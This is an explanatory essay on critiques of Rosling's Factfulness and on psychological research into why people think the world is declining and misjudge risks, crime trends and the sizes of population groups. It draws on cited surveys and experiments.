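Bergh checked this directly. In 2017, for a book of his own, he had picked 19 measures to sum up the message of Hans Rosling and two similar writers, Matt Ridley and Johan Norberg, and all 19 were improving for as far as the data went. When he looked again in 2024, literacy, infant mortality, access to drinking water and the murder rate were still improving. Others had stalled or reversed:

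- Undernourishment rose during the pandemic and had not fallen back.
- Child labour had stopped declining.
- The number of armed conflicts had risen for ten years, and 2022 was the deadliest year since the 1980s.
- The share of people living in democracies was falling.

He concludes that the world is still getting richer and healthier, but also warmer, more violent and less democratic.

Some of this was predictable from how he chose the measures. He took them from writers who argued that the world was getting better, so the measures were improving when he chose them, and some trends on any such list will later reverse. A list of improving trends is therefore a poor forecast of what will improve next, though the reversals don't make the original figures wrong.

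### Is the selection one-sided?

*Factfulness* has many graphs of bad things declining and good things rising. Christian Berggren, a Swedish professor of industrial management, pointed out in the Quillette article *The One-Sided Worldview of Hans Rosling* that the book has no graphs of bad things rising. It charts oil spills but not ocean plastic, hunger but not obesity, and sulphur dioxide per person but not air pollution in Asia, which killed an estimated 1.1 million people in India in 2017, 50 per cent more than in 1990.

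The book's text does mention some bad trends. Rosling Rönnlund and Rosling give figures for two of them: yearly deaths from terrorism rose from 2,200 in 1999 to 32,765 in 2014, and the share of fish stocks within sustainable limits fell from 90 per cent in 1974 to 68.6 per cent in 2013. But readers are more likely to remember the graphs.

Berggren's stronger argument is that the trends in the graphs caused some of the missing ones. People became richer by burning fossil fuels and using more of almost every material. He calculates that if everyone reached the book's top two income levels, and consumption at those levels kept growing as it has for 50 years, resource use and emissions would rise eight- to tenfold. This assumes that a trend will continue, an assumption Rosling warned against. Bergh notes that more and more countries combine economic growth with falling emissions, even counting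 the goods they import. But global emissions have not fallen, so Berggren is right that a reader needs this trend to judge the others. A reply to him, excerpted in RealClearWorld's *The One-sided Worldview of Eco-Pessimists* (2018), places him in the tradition of Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outgrow the food supply. That comparison is a fair reason to distrust his forecasts, but it doesn't explain why the book leaves out these graphs.

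Frank Götmark, a member of the Overpopulation Project, counted 11 quiz questions about people and two about the environment, which cover the three species and global warming. He also objects to a graph that shows protected areas growing from 0.03 per cent of the world's land in 1900 to 15 per cent in 2016. The graph is accurate, but farming and forestry took over huge areas of wild land in the same period, so the total area of wild land shrank.

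Paulsen objects that Rosling's famous charts use averages, showing each country as one bubble and hiding the differences within it. In the United States, the average income of the poorer half of adults has stayed at about $16,000 since 1980, while that of the top 1 per cent has tripled. In *Roslings poäng var att framgångar ger lärdomar* ("Rosling's point was that successes offer lessons"), Bergh (2019) replies that another Gapminder chart shows these differences, with inequality falling across the world as a whole while rising within most countries. Bergh adds that the United States is unusual, and that in Sweden the incomes of the poorest fifth grew by about a third between 2000 and the late 2010s.

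Paulsen also argues that we should compare today's child deaths with the number that today's wealth and medicine could prevent, not with past deaths. This is a moral argument, so the quiz's statistics can't settle it. It doesn't conflict with the quiz either, since a person can know that child deaths have fallen and still consider the remaining deaths a scandal.

Ola Rosling has rejected the label of optimist more than once. "It's just news," he said in The Guardian's *The scientists with reasons to be cheerful* (2015). He thought the news seemed good only because people's default view is so negative, and he named refugees, climate change and American inequality as bad news. In 2018 he told the Overpopulation Project that *Factfulness* was not meant to lean towards optimism, and he asked for questions on neglected facts, "Good or bad".

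The book's defence is that "things can be both bad and better", as the Cato Institute quotes it. This distinction answers critics who say that Rosling ignored suffering. But it doesn't cover things that are bad and getting worse, such as emissions, and Berggren and Götmark found those trends missing. Rosling himself advised against countering bad news with more good news, because that could create "a self-deceiving, comforting, misleading bias in the other direction", according to Marianas Variety's *Both bad and better*.

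A set of true facts can mislead. A reader who finished *Factfulness* having learned only to pick the most hopeful answer would get at least nine of the 12 scored questions right without knowing anything about the world. The same rule would give the wrong answer to all five questions that the Overpopulation Project proposed.

The critics' facts are selective too. One of their questions uses an index showing that wildlife populations fell by an average of 58 per cent between 1970 and 2012. In a comment below the article, Dag Lindgren compared two surveys of Swedish birds. In the survey where volunteers chose the sites, usually near their homes, birds had declined much as in the index. The other survey, a systematic sample of the whole country that began in 2000, showed no decline.

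The quiz is meant to correct mostly pessimistic errors, so it is reasonable that most of its correct answers are hopeful. This becomes a problem when readers treat the quiz as a summary of the state of the world, which the book's subtitle, "Why Things Are Better Than You Think", encourages them to do.

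## Why do people think that things are getting worse?

Most of the facts that people get wrong on the Gapminder test are about things that have improved, and many people also think the world as a whole is getting worse. Rosling cites a survey of 30 countries in which a majority said this. Our World in Data's *Optimism and Pessimism* (2018) reports a YouGov survey in which only 3 per cent of people in France and Australia thought the world was getting better. The share was higher in poorer countries.

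Rosling blames the negativity instinct, which he defines as the tendency to notice the bad more than the good. He gives three reasons for it in a chapter of *Factfulness*, excerpted in Chief Executive as *Why Things Are Better Than You Think* (2018). People remember the past as better than it was. Journalists and activists report selectively, since a journalist who wrote about flights that didn't crash would lose their job. And people feel that it is heartless to say things are improving while they are still bad. Rosling introduces this last reason with "My guess" and gives no data for it.

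Psychologists use a narrower term, negativity bias, for the tendency of bad information to draw more attention and carry more weight than equally strong good information. This bias can explain why the world looks bad, but not, on its own, why it seems to be getting worse. Someone who notices mostly bad news today also noticed mostly bad news 20 years ago, so both periods should look equally grim. The present could look worse than the past if bad memories fade or if the supply of bad news grows.

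### Do people remember the past too kindly?

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, studied one version of the belief, that people are less kind and honest than they used to be. In polling archives, they found 177 questions on the subject that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said that morals had declined. They also found 58 similar questions asked of 354,120 people in 59 other countries, and a majority reported decline on 86 per cent of them.

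They then ran their own surveys, in which Americans rated on a seven-point scale how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times. The average rating was 4.91 for the year 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. Liberals and conservatives both saw a decline, though conservatives saw a larger one. Older people reported a larger total decline than younger people because they were looking back over more years. The perceived decline per year was the same at every age, which makes it unlikely that it comes from people becoming grumpier as they grow old.

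To find out whether morals had really declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked for questions about the present that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. They found 107, which about 4.5 million Americans had answered between 1965 and 2020. Many were about particular acts, such as whether someone had mugged the respondent in the past year, or whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue. The answers hardly changed, and on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in them. If people had been getting steadily worse since 1949, the answers should have shown some of that decline.

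Their explanation combines two biases that other psychologists had already documented. People hear more about strangers behaving badly than well, partly because they pay more attention to bad behaviour and partly because the media report more of it. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, or lose more of their emotional force. Suppose that every year someone hears 60 stories about bad behaviour and 40 about good behaviour. Twenty years later, this person has forgotten half of the bad stories from the first year and a quarter of the good ones, which leaves 30 of each. That year now seems half good and the present only 40 per cent good, although the mixture of stories has not changed.

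Rosling similarly writes that constant bad news gives people a feeling of doom, and that this feeling is stronger because they can't remember how bad the past was.

### Why does the decline seem to start at birth?

The explanation is easy to test. If it is right, people should see a decline during their own lifetimes but none in the decades before. A person born in 1970 has no memories of 1930 or 1950 that could fade, so neither year should look better than the other.

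Mastroianni and Gilbert tested this by asking 387 Americans to rate people at five points in time, the earliest about 40 years before the respondent was born. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, ran the study again with 533 people and published the results in *Report #10* (2024). The table shows how much the average rating changed from each point to the next.

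| Period | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 20 years before birth | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| From 20 years before birth to birth | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| From birth to age 20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| From age 20 to today | −0.68 | −0.73 |

The two sets of figures are very close. Both studies found clear declines after birth, and neither found a statistically significant change before it. Clearer Thinking also tested the two changes before birth and found both small enough to count as practically zero.

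In this simple form, the explanation accounts for the flat line before birth but not for its height. In the original study, people rated the years before their birth about 5.1 out of 7, higher than any time they could remember. Without information, they might just as well have chosen 4, the middle of the scale. It seems plausible that they assume strangers are fairly decent until they hear otherwise, but the experiment didn't test this.

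The mechanism also predicts that people will see less decline, if any, in those they know personally, because they hear plenty of good things about them. In a separate survey, 283 people said that people in general had got worse between 2005 and 2020, but that the individuals they knew in both years had got better, by 0.23 points. Mastroianni and Gilbert say there could be many other reasons for this result. For example, people choose their friends and drop the ones who treat them badly. They conclude only that their mechanism is a viable explanation.

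### Is the moral decline really an illusion?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks Mastroianni and Gilbert showed that people believe morality is declining, but not that the belief is false. In Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, he points out that their data on this belief go back to 1949, while most of their questions about current behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015. Only one, which asks whether people are afraid to walk alone near their homes at night, goes back to the 1960s. Recorded violent crime is about two and a half times as high as it was then, but the answers have barely changed, perhaps because many people moved to safer suburbs.

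His best example is trust. The share of Americans who find other people trustworthy fell from about 45 to about 30 per cent over some 50 years, yet the paper counts this among the answers that didn't change, because the year explained only 0.8 per cent of the variation. Alexander suspected that this statistic made a large effect look small but wasn't sure. A short calculation shows that he was right. People's answers differ far more within any one year than the average changes over time. With about 37.5 per cent saying yes overall, the total variance is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. A steady fall of 15 percentage points adds a variance between years of 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019, which is 0.8 per cent of the total.

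So a change that most people would call dramatic can explain less than 1 per cent of the variation. On a question that splits people evenly, the share saying yes could shift by 17 points and stay under that limit. This weakens the claim that the answers were stable, but it doesn't show that most of them got worse. Falling trust is also ambiguous evidence, because people who wrongly believe that others have become dishonest will also say that they trust them less.

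Laboratory games give a cleaner measure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or to gain at the other's expense. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite an analysis by other researchers, which found that cooperation in such games rose between 1956 and 2017. Most people they asked thought it had fallen, and paying for accurate answers didn't remove this belief. However, a game between strangers in a laboratory is very different from everyday kindness.

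Alexander also offers a rival explanation, that each generation judges by the standards it grew up with. An American born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church, staying chaste until marriage and avoiding drugs. Since then, church membership has fallen from 75 to 50 per cent of Americans, and the share who have used marijuana has risen from 4 to 49 per cent. By those standards, morality has declined. Mastroianni and Gilbert deliberately excluded subjects such as churchgoing because people disagree about whether they are moral questions.

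This could explain why the decline seems to start at birth, since a person's own standards fit that period best. It also predicts that morals should seem to rise in the decades before birth, as society approaches those standards. Alexander noticed a small rise in the original study, and the replication found it again, so it may be real. But it is only 0.09 points, compared with a fall of about 0.9 or 1.0 after birth. The rise may be small because people know too little about earlier times to notice how different morals were then. The idea also doesn't easily explain why friends and relatives seemed to improve between 2005 and 2020, because their standards have presumably drifted along with everyone else's.

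The claim that Americans have reported decline at the same rate for 70 years is weaker. Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse?* (2026) observes that the 177 results come from more than 70 different questions, and that Mastroianni and Gilbert's model ignores the differences between them. If pollsters in the early decades more often asked questions that invite gloomy answers, this could hide a real trend. The blog post also examines two questions that pollsters repeated often. Satisfaction with the country's direction on "morals and ethics" fell clearly over time. Answers on whether moral values were getting better or worse showed no clear trend, though they may have become gloomier after 2004.

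Satisfaction also rose briefly at the end of 2001, presumably because Americans felt united after the attacks of 11 September. A bias that all humans share can't explain such changes, so events and how people hear about them must matter too.

Remembering the past too kindly probably matters less for the Gapminder questions, because hardly anyone in Sweden or Japan personally remembers how many Malawian children got vaccines in 1997. People's beliefs about such things come mostly from school and the news.

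### Does bad news attract more readers?

Upworthy, an American website that was very popular around 2013, tested its headlines on its readers. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, and the site showed each visitor one at random and counted the clicks. Because the headlines were assigned randomly, a difference in clicks must come from the wording, or from the picture where that varied too.

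Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, which Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. They used a dictionary to count positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent.

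These effects are small. On average, 139 of every 10,000 people who saw a headline clicked on it, and one more negative word would bring in about three more people. The difference is negligible for a single reader, but an editor who keeps choosing the most-clicked headlines from thousands of tests will end up with more negative ones. Upworthy marketed itself as a source of positive news, so its readers weren't an obvious audience for negative headlines.

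The results for particular emotions fit Rosling's theory less well. Robertson and colleagues had expected fearful and angry words to attract clicks, as they would if people craved drama. Sad words attracted clicks, but fearful words reduced them and angry words made no clear difference.

A headline can also contain negative words without reporting bad news. In one experiment, the headline with the most clicks was a joke for cannabis smokers, which the dictionary counted as negative because it contained a swear word. Other dictionaries gave similar results, so the main finding is probably sound, but it partly reflects the tone of the headlines.

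Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, analysed the same archive by a different method. They compared 24,333 pairs of headlines for the same story to find which features the more successful one tended to have. Negative words helped again, raising a headline's odds of winning by about 20 per cent, while positive words had no significant effect. The wording as a whole predicted the winner only 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Words such as "I" and "she" helped at least as much as negative words, so an interest in other people may draw readers as strongly as an interest in disaster. Both teams found that negative words help, so the effect doesn't depend on the method, but both used Upworthy's data, so it may not hold for other publishers.

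The figures for sharing are much larger. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, followed 95,282 articles published from 2019 to 2021 by the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post. Users of Facebook and Twitter posted links to negative articles 1.91 times as often as to the others. Negative articles received 98 per cent more posts on Facebook and 34 per cent more on Twitter.

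This study compared different stories, whereas the Upworthy tests compared different headlines for the same story. Negative articles are often about wars, deaths and scandals, which people might share because they matter. Watson and colleagues adjusted for many features of the articles, including their topics, but no adjustment can make stories about different events equivalent, so some of the 91 per cent surely reflects what the stories were about. Earlier studies gave mixed results. Among Dutch news articles, for instance, a positive tone predicted sharing better than a negative one, and positive New York Times articles were more likely to make the paper's list of most-emailed stories.

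None of this shows what readers believe. A click shows that a headline interested someone, who may have doubted it, wanted to help, or come away reassured. Robertson and colleagues say they make no claims about how readers felt. Clicks would lead to a belief in decline only if publishers responded by producing more bad news, and readers took that news as typical and concluded that things used to be better.

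The growth of the news matters for the last of these. Rosling argues that journalists now report suffering that would once have gone unnoticed, and Gapminder's *The Negativity Instinct* warns that more bad news can come from better surveillance instead of a worsening world. Watson and colleagues cite research showing that the media concentrate more and more on bad events. If bad news has grown faster than bad events, even a reader with a perfect memory would think the world was getting worse. An experiment could test this by changing the news people read for some months, then asking them about trends. The Upworthy and sharing studies didn't do this.

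### Do people raise their standards as things improve?

People may also fail to notice progress because their idea of a problem expands as the problem shrinks. In 2018, David Levari, Gilbert and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change. They showed people hundreds of coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started to call some purple dots blue. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

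Other researchers usually find the opposite. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, notes that observers who rarely meet a target typically become more reluctant to report one. The direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn after each answer if they were right. The public gets very little such feedback about the state of society, so Levari's result may apply better here, but that is a guess.

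If people widen their definition of a problem as it becomes less common, someone who thought of bullying as physical violence in 1990 and now includes cruel messages could see as much bullying as ever, although children hit each other less. An improving world would then seem unchanged, and it would seem worse only if the definition widened faster than the problem shrank. A widening definition also doesn't explain wrong answers to questions whose terms are fixed, such as how many children have had a vaccine.

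Changing standards also complicate the research on morals. Mastroianni and Gilbert reasonably argue that questions about letting a stranger go ahead in a queue mean the same in every decade. But they also used vaguer questions, such as whether people had treated the respondent with respect. Steady answers to those could hide an improvement if people now expect more respect than they used to.

### Why are people more hopeful about their own lives?

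People who think their country is in trouble often expect to be fine themselves. In the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys from 1995 to 2015, about 60 per cent of people expected their own job situation to stay the same and 20 per cent expected it to improve, according to Our World in Data. Most of the same people expected their country's economy to stay the same or get worse. Britons said problems were more serious in the country as a whole than in their own area. In most countries in an international survey from the early 1990s, people rated the environment worse the further away it was, from their own community to the whole world.

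The simplest explanation is that people know their own surroundings from experience and distant places from the news. Paul Dolan, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, gives three other reasons for the gloomy answers:

- People rarely think about the state of the nation, so they make up an answer on the spot, which may not be what they really believe.
- The question itself suggests that something is wrong. Nobody would bother to ask if everything were fine.
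- Recent events weigh heavily on the answer, because they come to mind easily. This is the availability heuristic.

Dolan's first reason fits badly with Mastroianni and Gilbert's results. Their respondents reported more decline over longer periods than over shorter ones, as people would if they had a consistent picture in mind. They also made exceptions, with 59 per cent saying the treatment of African Americans had improved. People just expressing a vague unease would have had little reason to do either.

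Martin Seligman, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, links optimism to control. People can do something about their own careers but very little about the national economy. This might explain how people feel about the future, but it is hard to see how it could affect what they believe about vaccination rates.

The gap between the two outlooks doesn't prove the gloomy one wrong. In a recession most people keep their jobs, so someone can correctly expect a bad year for the country and an ordinary one at work. When the two outlooks do conflict, the personal one may be wrong. Newlyweds tend to dismiss the possibility of divorce, although about 40 per cent of British marriages end that way, and smokers underestimate their risk of cancer.

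### Do people want to believe the worst?

If Rosling's guess about heartlessness is right, people resist good news because accepting it feels like looking away from suffering. People might equally welcome good news because it is pleasant. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2022) tested whether people are motivated to believe good news or to reject it.

The economist Michael Thaler asked about 1,500 Americans to estimate figures such as infant mortality, global poverty and the share of children who survive a form of leukaemia. Participants gave a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate. The message came from one of two equally likely sources, one always right and the other always wrong. Participants judged how likely it was that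 the message came from the truthful source, and they could earn money for accuracy.

In this design, the message carries no information about whether its source is truthful. Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower must also think that the truthful source and the lying one were each 50 per cent likely to say "higher". They should therefore always put the chance that the message came from the truthful source at 50 per cent. If people trust hopeful messages more than gloomy ones, or the reverse, that can only come from what they want to believe.

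Participants trusted good news 57.5 per cent of the time and bad news 57.8 per cent, so they were slightly too trusting but didn't favour either kind. Even people whose first guesses were too gloomy or too hopeful didn't favour news that leaned the same way. The same method did detect other motives. Participants trusted news that flattered their political party 5.3 percentage points more, and news that they had done better than expected on the test 8.5 points more. Watson and colleagues found something similar in sharing, where a negative tone increased sharing more for articles about the other political side.

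So people don't seem to be attached to gloomy beliefs about child deaths or poverty in the way they are to beliefs about politics or themselves. This conclusion is limited because participants were only told that a number was higher or lower, which would stir up less feeling than a photograph of a starving child. They also judged the messages privately, so they might still think it callous to say aloud that poverty is falling.

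There is some evidence against this explanation too. In the Georgian survey, almost everyone told an interviewer face to face that fewer children die now than a century ago. Reluctance to sound heartless also can't explain why someone would put the world's vaccination rate at 20 per cent, since that question isn't about whether anything has improved.

Participants' first guesses were too pessimistic 54.6 per cent of the time, a much smaller bias than on the Gapminder test. Thaler hadn't chosen his topics because the public did badly on them, and his participants could write any number. This suggests people are slightly too pessimistic in general and badly wrong about particular subjects.

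In surveys, people who know less about the world tend to be more pessimistic about it. According to Our World in Data, only 17 per cent of people who got none of the Ipsos MORI questions on global development right expected the world to be better off in 15 years, and the best-informed people were the most hopeful. But poverty and child mortality were falling, so anyone who assumes that everything is getting worse will get the questions wrong. The correlation would therefore appear whether ignorance makes people pessimistic or pessimism makes them guess wrong.

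## Why do rare dangers seem common?

Rosling's fear instinct concerns particular dangers, such as murder or a plane crash, rather than whether the world is getting worse. According to Gapminder's *The Fear Instinct*, natural fears of violence, captivity and contamination make people overestimate those risks, because frightening things get people's attention. That account doesn't explain why people think the things they notice are common, but the availability heuristic, one of the mental shortcuts Tversky and Kahneman described, can.

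### How does a memory become an estimate?

Suppose someone has to estimate how many people in their country die in fires each year. They think of fires they have heard about, and if several come to mind quickly, they conclude that such deaths are common. This often works, because common events leave more memories than rare ones. It fails when an event is memorable for some other reason, such as its violence or a week of news coverage.

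Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the effect in 1973 without using anything frightening. They played people recorded lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One group wrote down the names they remembered, and on average recalled about 12 of the famous names and eight of the others. Another group said whether their list contained more men or more women, and 80 of the 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

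In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and three colleagues showed Americans two causes of death at a time and asked which killed more people. Strokes killed nearly twice as many Americans as all accidents combined, but about 80 per cent of participants chose accidents. Asthma killed about 20 times as many as tornadoes, but most participants chose tornadoes. Participants tended to judge a cause common if it had killed a friend or relative, or if they had often heard about it in the media.

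Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, used the same causes of death with 85 students at the University of Basel. The students also estimated how many people in Switzerland died of each cause each year. The table compares some of their median estimates with the official averages for 1999–2004.

| Cause of death | Deaths a year | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 1.3 | 0 |
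| Botulism (a form of food poisoning) | 2.8 | 34 |
| Homicide | 67 | 50 |
| Asthma | 145 | 50 |
| All accidents | 2,094 | 1,000 |
| Stroke | 2,793 | 500 |
| Heart disease | 24,095 | 1,000 |

The Swiss students, like the Americans, thought that accidents killed more people than strokes. They didn't repeat the Americans' mistake about tornadoes, although on average they could recall about 14 tornado deaths from news and films. They evidently knew that those deaths had happened elsewhere, so they weren't simply basing their estimates on whatever came to mind.

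Murder is the textbook example of a death that people overestimate, but the students Pachur and colleagues studied slightly underestimated the number of murders. They also ranked murder about correctly among causes of death. Thirteen causes had higher estimates, which puts murder joint 14th, and it was really 15th. Pachur and colleagues write that the students overestimated murder by ranking it eighth, but it comes eighth only if causes with the same estimate share a single place. The students underestimated asthma by much more, giving it the same estimate as murder although it killed twice as many people. On average they could recall 80 murders from the media and no deaths from asthma.

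Most of the errors in the full list have little to do with fear. The median estimate was too high for 21 of the 22 rarest causes of death, which each killed fewer than 23 people a year, and too low for all 16 causes that killed more than 60. The students estimated that vitamin poisoning killed ten people a year, when it killed none. Almost nobody could recall a case, and it was one of the causes they dreaded least. Nobody can guess less than zero, so any mistake about such a cause has to be an overestimate.

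An earlier comparison also suggests that memorable examples only partly explain why rare dangers seem common. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested four possible mechanisms, and two predicted people's choices about equally well. In one, people count cases among the people they know. In the other, they have a fair sense of how common each danger is, but their estimates shift towards the middle. That shift makes rare dangers seem more common even if nobody finds them vivid or frightening. People make similar errors when they estimate shares of a population.

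### Do people judge by fear or by the people they know?

Slovic and other researchers proposed the affect heuristic as a rival explanation to availability. It holds that people judge a hazard by their feelings about it instead of searching for examples. Someone who dreads cancer more than diabetes would then conclude that cancer kills more people. Slovic found that dread depends partly on whether people choose the risk, whether they can control it and whether it could kill many at once.

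Another of Slovic's results doesn't fit the idea that fear inflates estimates of deaths. In a 1979 study he published with Baruch Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, participants rated nuclear power the riskiest hazard on a list but gave it the lowest death toll. They feared it without believing that it killed many people. If "risk" includes the chance of a catastrophe, these answers are consistent, and past death counts wouldn't prove them wrong.

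Pachur and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. In their first study, 33 students compared 24 types of cancer, two at a time, and said which killed more people in Switzerland. They also rated how much dread each cancer inspired and counted the deaths from it among their family, friends and acquaintances. On the pairs where both measures gave a prediction, the counts predicted 74 per cent of the students' choices and the dread ratings 54 per cent, little better than a coin toss.

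In their second study, which used the longer list of causes, the results were closer, at 82 per cent for the counts and 77 per cent for the better of two measures of dread. Adding the cases that students recalled from the media made the counts a worse predictor. This is evidence against the simplest version of Rosling's explanation, in which frightening reports make people think that frightening deaths are common.

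However, most young people know few people who have died, so in the second study the counts favoured one cause over the other in only 29 per cent of pairs. When the counts didn't favour either cause, about a third of the students seemed to turn to dread. Another third seemed to combine counts and dread for every pair. The participants were mostly female students in their early twenties, and older people would have more deaths to count.

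These studies measured what people remembered without changing it, so they couldn't show cause and effect. A later experiment with 143 people varied how many deaths among people they knew participants had to think of, and used pictures to make the risks feel more or less upsetting. Thinking of more deaths raised participants' estimates of how many people die, whichever pictures they saw. The pictures also affected the estimates, but less.

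Dread had more influence when the Basel students were asked how much the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cause. The median answer was 35,000 Swiss francs for leukaemia and lymphoma and about 11,000 for gall bladder cancer. Dread and the counts predicted these answers about equally well. So fear may affect what people want governments to do more than it affects their estimates of how many people die.

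If people mainly count cases among people they know, they should be fairly good at judging dangers close to home and bad at judging dangers in places where they know nobody. In the second study, these counts pointed to the deadlier cause about four times out of five.

### Why do most Americans think that crime is rising?

In all but three of 32 Gallup polls between 1989 and 2025, most Americans said there was more crime in the country than a year earlier, according to Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions*. In November 2026 the share who said this was 46 per cent, the lowest since 2001, according to Asher's *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (2026).

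Official figures mostly show the opposite. According to the rates in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), violent crime per person fell by about 31 per cent between 2006 and 2025. It rose noticeably in 2015, 2016 and 2020, and perhaps in 2022, so the majority was sometimes right. But the murder rate in 2025, at 4.1 per 100,000 people, equalled the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936.

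Police records leave out crimes that nobody reports, so the government also surveys people about whether they have been victims. The survey shows a long decline too. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024* gives a rate of 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people aged 12 or older, about a third of the 1993 level according to *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026).

The public hasn't always missed the trend. Lopez and Graham point out that as crime fell between 1992 and 2001, the share of people who thought it was rising also fell, from 89 per cent to 42 per cent. But from 2005 to 2024 that share averaged 69 per cent, although crime fell in most years. A constant, inborn fear of violence can't explain this change.

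Availability may partly explain why rare dangers seem common. Lopez and Graham found that opinion followed large changes in the murder rate more closely than changes in crime as a whole, and murder gets the most media attention of any crime. Personal experience also mattered. For each additional type of crime that someone's household had suffered in the past year, the odds of their saying that crime was up nationally were about 30 per cent higher.

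Americans worry far more about crime in the country as a whole than about crime where they live. Since 2000, the share who call crime a very or extremely serious problem has averaged 43 percentage points higher for the country than for their own area. Both views could be accurate if crime is concentrated in a few places where most people don't live. Their answers about whether crime has risen are harder to reconcile. In Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025), 49 per cent said that crime had risen nationally, but only 30 per cent said that it had risen in their area. Crime could rise nationally without many people seeing an increase around them, but this would have to happen year after year to account for the polls.

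Gallup gives the usual explanation for such gaps, that people judge crime near home from experience and crime elsewhere from the media. This fits the finding that people prefer to count cases among those they know. But people don't extend those counts to the whole country, or they would give the same answer about local and national crime. The Basel result that cases in the media hardly affect people's judgements may therefore not apply to national crime. Asking which of two causes kills more people is also very different from asking how crime has changed since last year, because the experiences of a few acquaintances are almost no evidence of a national trend.

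Party loyalty matters too. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025, between the second and third polls in this table.

| Gallup poll | Republicans who said crime had risen | Democrats who said crime had risen |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 90% | 58% |
| 2024 | 90% | 29% |
| 2025 | 54% | 46% |
| 2026 | 35% | 45% |

Violent crime fell in each of these years, and the fall in 2025 was the largest on record. Falling crime could explain why Republicans became more cheerful after 2024, but not why Democrats became gloomier at the same time. In 27 of the 32 years that Asher counted, supporters of the party out of power were more likely to say that crime was rising.

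Lopez and Graham found that party made no significant difference, which seems to contradict this, but approval of the president was among the factors they had controlled for. People who approved of the president had 55 per cent lower odds of saying that crime had risen nationally. Because Republicans mostly approve of Republican presidents and Democrats of Democratic ones, controlling for approval leaves little for party to explain. People might also approve of a president because they think that crime is down, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for a 36-point drop among Republicans within a year.

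Some respondents may not believe what they tell the pollster. John Roman of NORC at the University of Chicago told The Marshall Project (*Are Americans Worried About Crime?*, 2025) that a growing number of people answer such questions to signal support for their party. If so, part of the swing reflects neither fear nor misperception. Party matters much less when people are asked about their own area. In 2025, 11 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats called local crime a serious problem.

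### How can someone work out a risk?

Rosling's remedy for fear is to calculate, using the formula risk = danger × exposure. In the case of flying, the danger is the chance that a single flight has a fatal accident, and the exposure is the number of flights that a person takes. Dziuban gives the book's figure of ten fatal accidents, or 0.000025 per cent of flights, which is one in 4 million. So for someone who takes four flights a year:

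1 in 4,000,000 × 4 = 1 in 1,000,000.

The chance of dying is a little lower, because some people survive accidents that kill others. Based on the FBI's murder rate for 2025, the average American had about a one in 24,000 chance of being murdered that year, some 40 times the flyer's risk.

Among the 15,522 homicide victims in the FBI's most detailed records for 2025, police listed 2,454, or 16 per cent, as the victims of strangers. The agencies that supply these records cover about 306 million people, so the chance of dying that way was roughly one in 125,000, or somewhat higher if strangers committed some of the killings in which police don't know who the killer was. That average covers very different people and situations, so someone who is afraid of strangers on the way home can start from it, then adjust for the neighbourhood and how often they walk there.

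*Factfulness* doesn't always follow its own formula for risk. To show that frightening events rarely kill, the book gives each one's share of all deaths, such as 0.001 per cent for plane crashes. Gapminder concedes in *Risks of dying* that a more relevant calculation would account for exposure. Plane crashes cause few deaths partly because flying is safe and partly because most people spend very little time in the air. A pilot who flies 400 times a year has 100 times the exposure of someone who flies four times. The pilot's risk of dying in a crash is therefore about one in 10,000, more than twice the average American's risk of being murdered.

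## Why do people overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones?

What Rosling calls the size instinct makes a single large number seem more important than it is. If 7.8 million American adults shared a habit, a headline could make it sound like a craze, although they would be only 3 per cent of the country's 260 million adults. Dividing such a number by the total is good advice, but people also make large mistakes about shares.

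In January 2022 the polling firm YouGov asked two samples of 1,000 Americans to guess what percentage of adults belonged to each of 43 groups. On average they thought that 27 per cent of adults were Muslim (the true figure is about 1 per cent) and that 21 per cent were transgender (0.6 per cent). They underestimated large groups, putting Christians at 58 per cent instead of 70 and high-school graduates at 65 per cent instead of 89. Their guesses were closest for groups that make up about half of the population, such as married people (55 per cent instead of 51).

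The size instinct might explain why people overestimate small groups, if they have heard a big number with nothing to compare it to. But it can't explain why they underestimate large groups, because the numbers for those are even bigger.

### Do people overestimate the groups that they fear?

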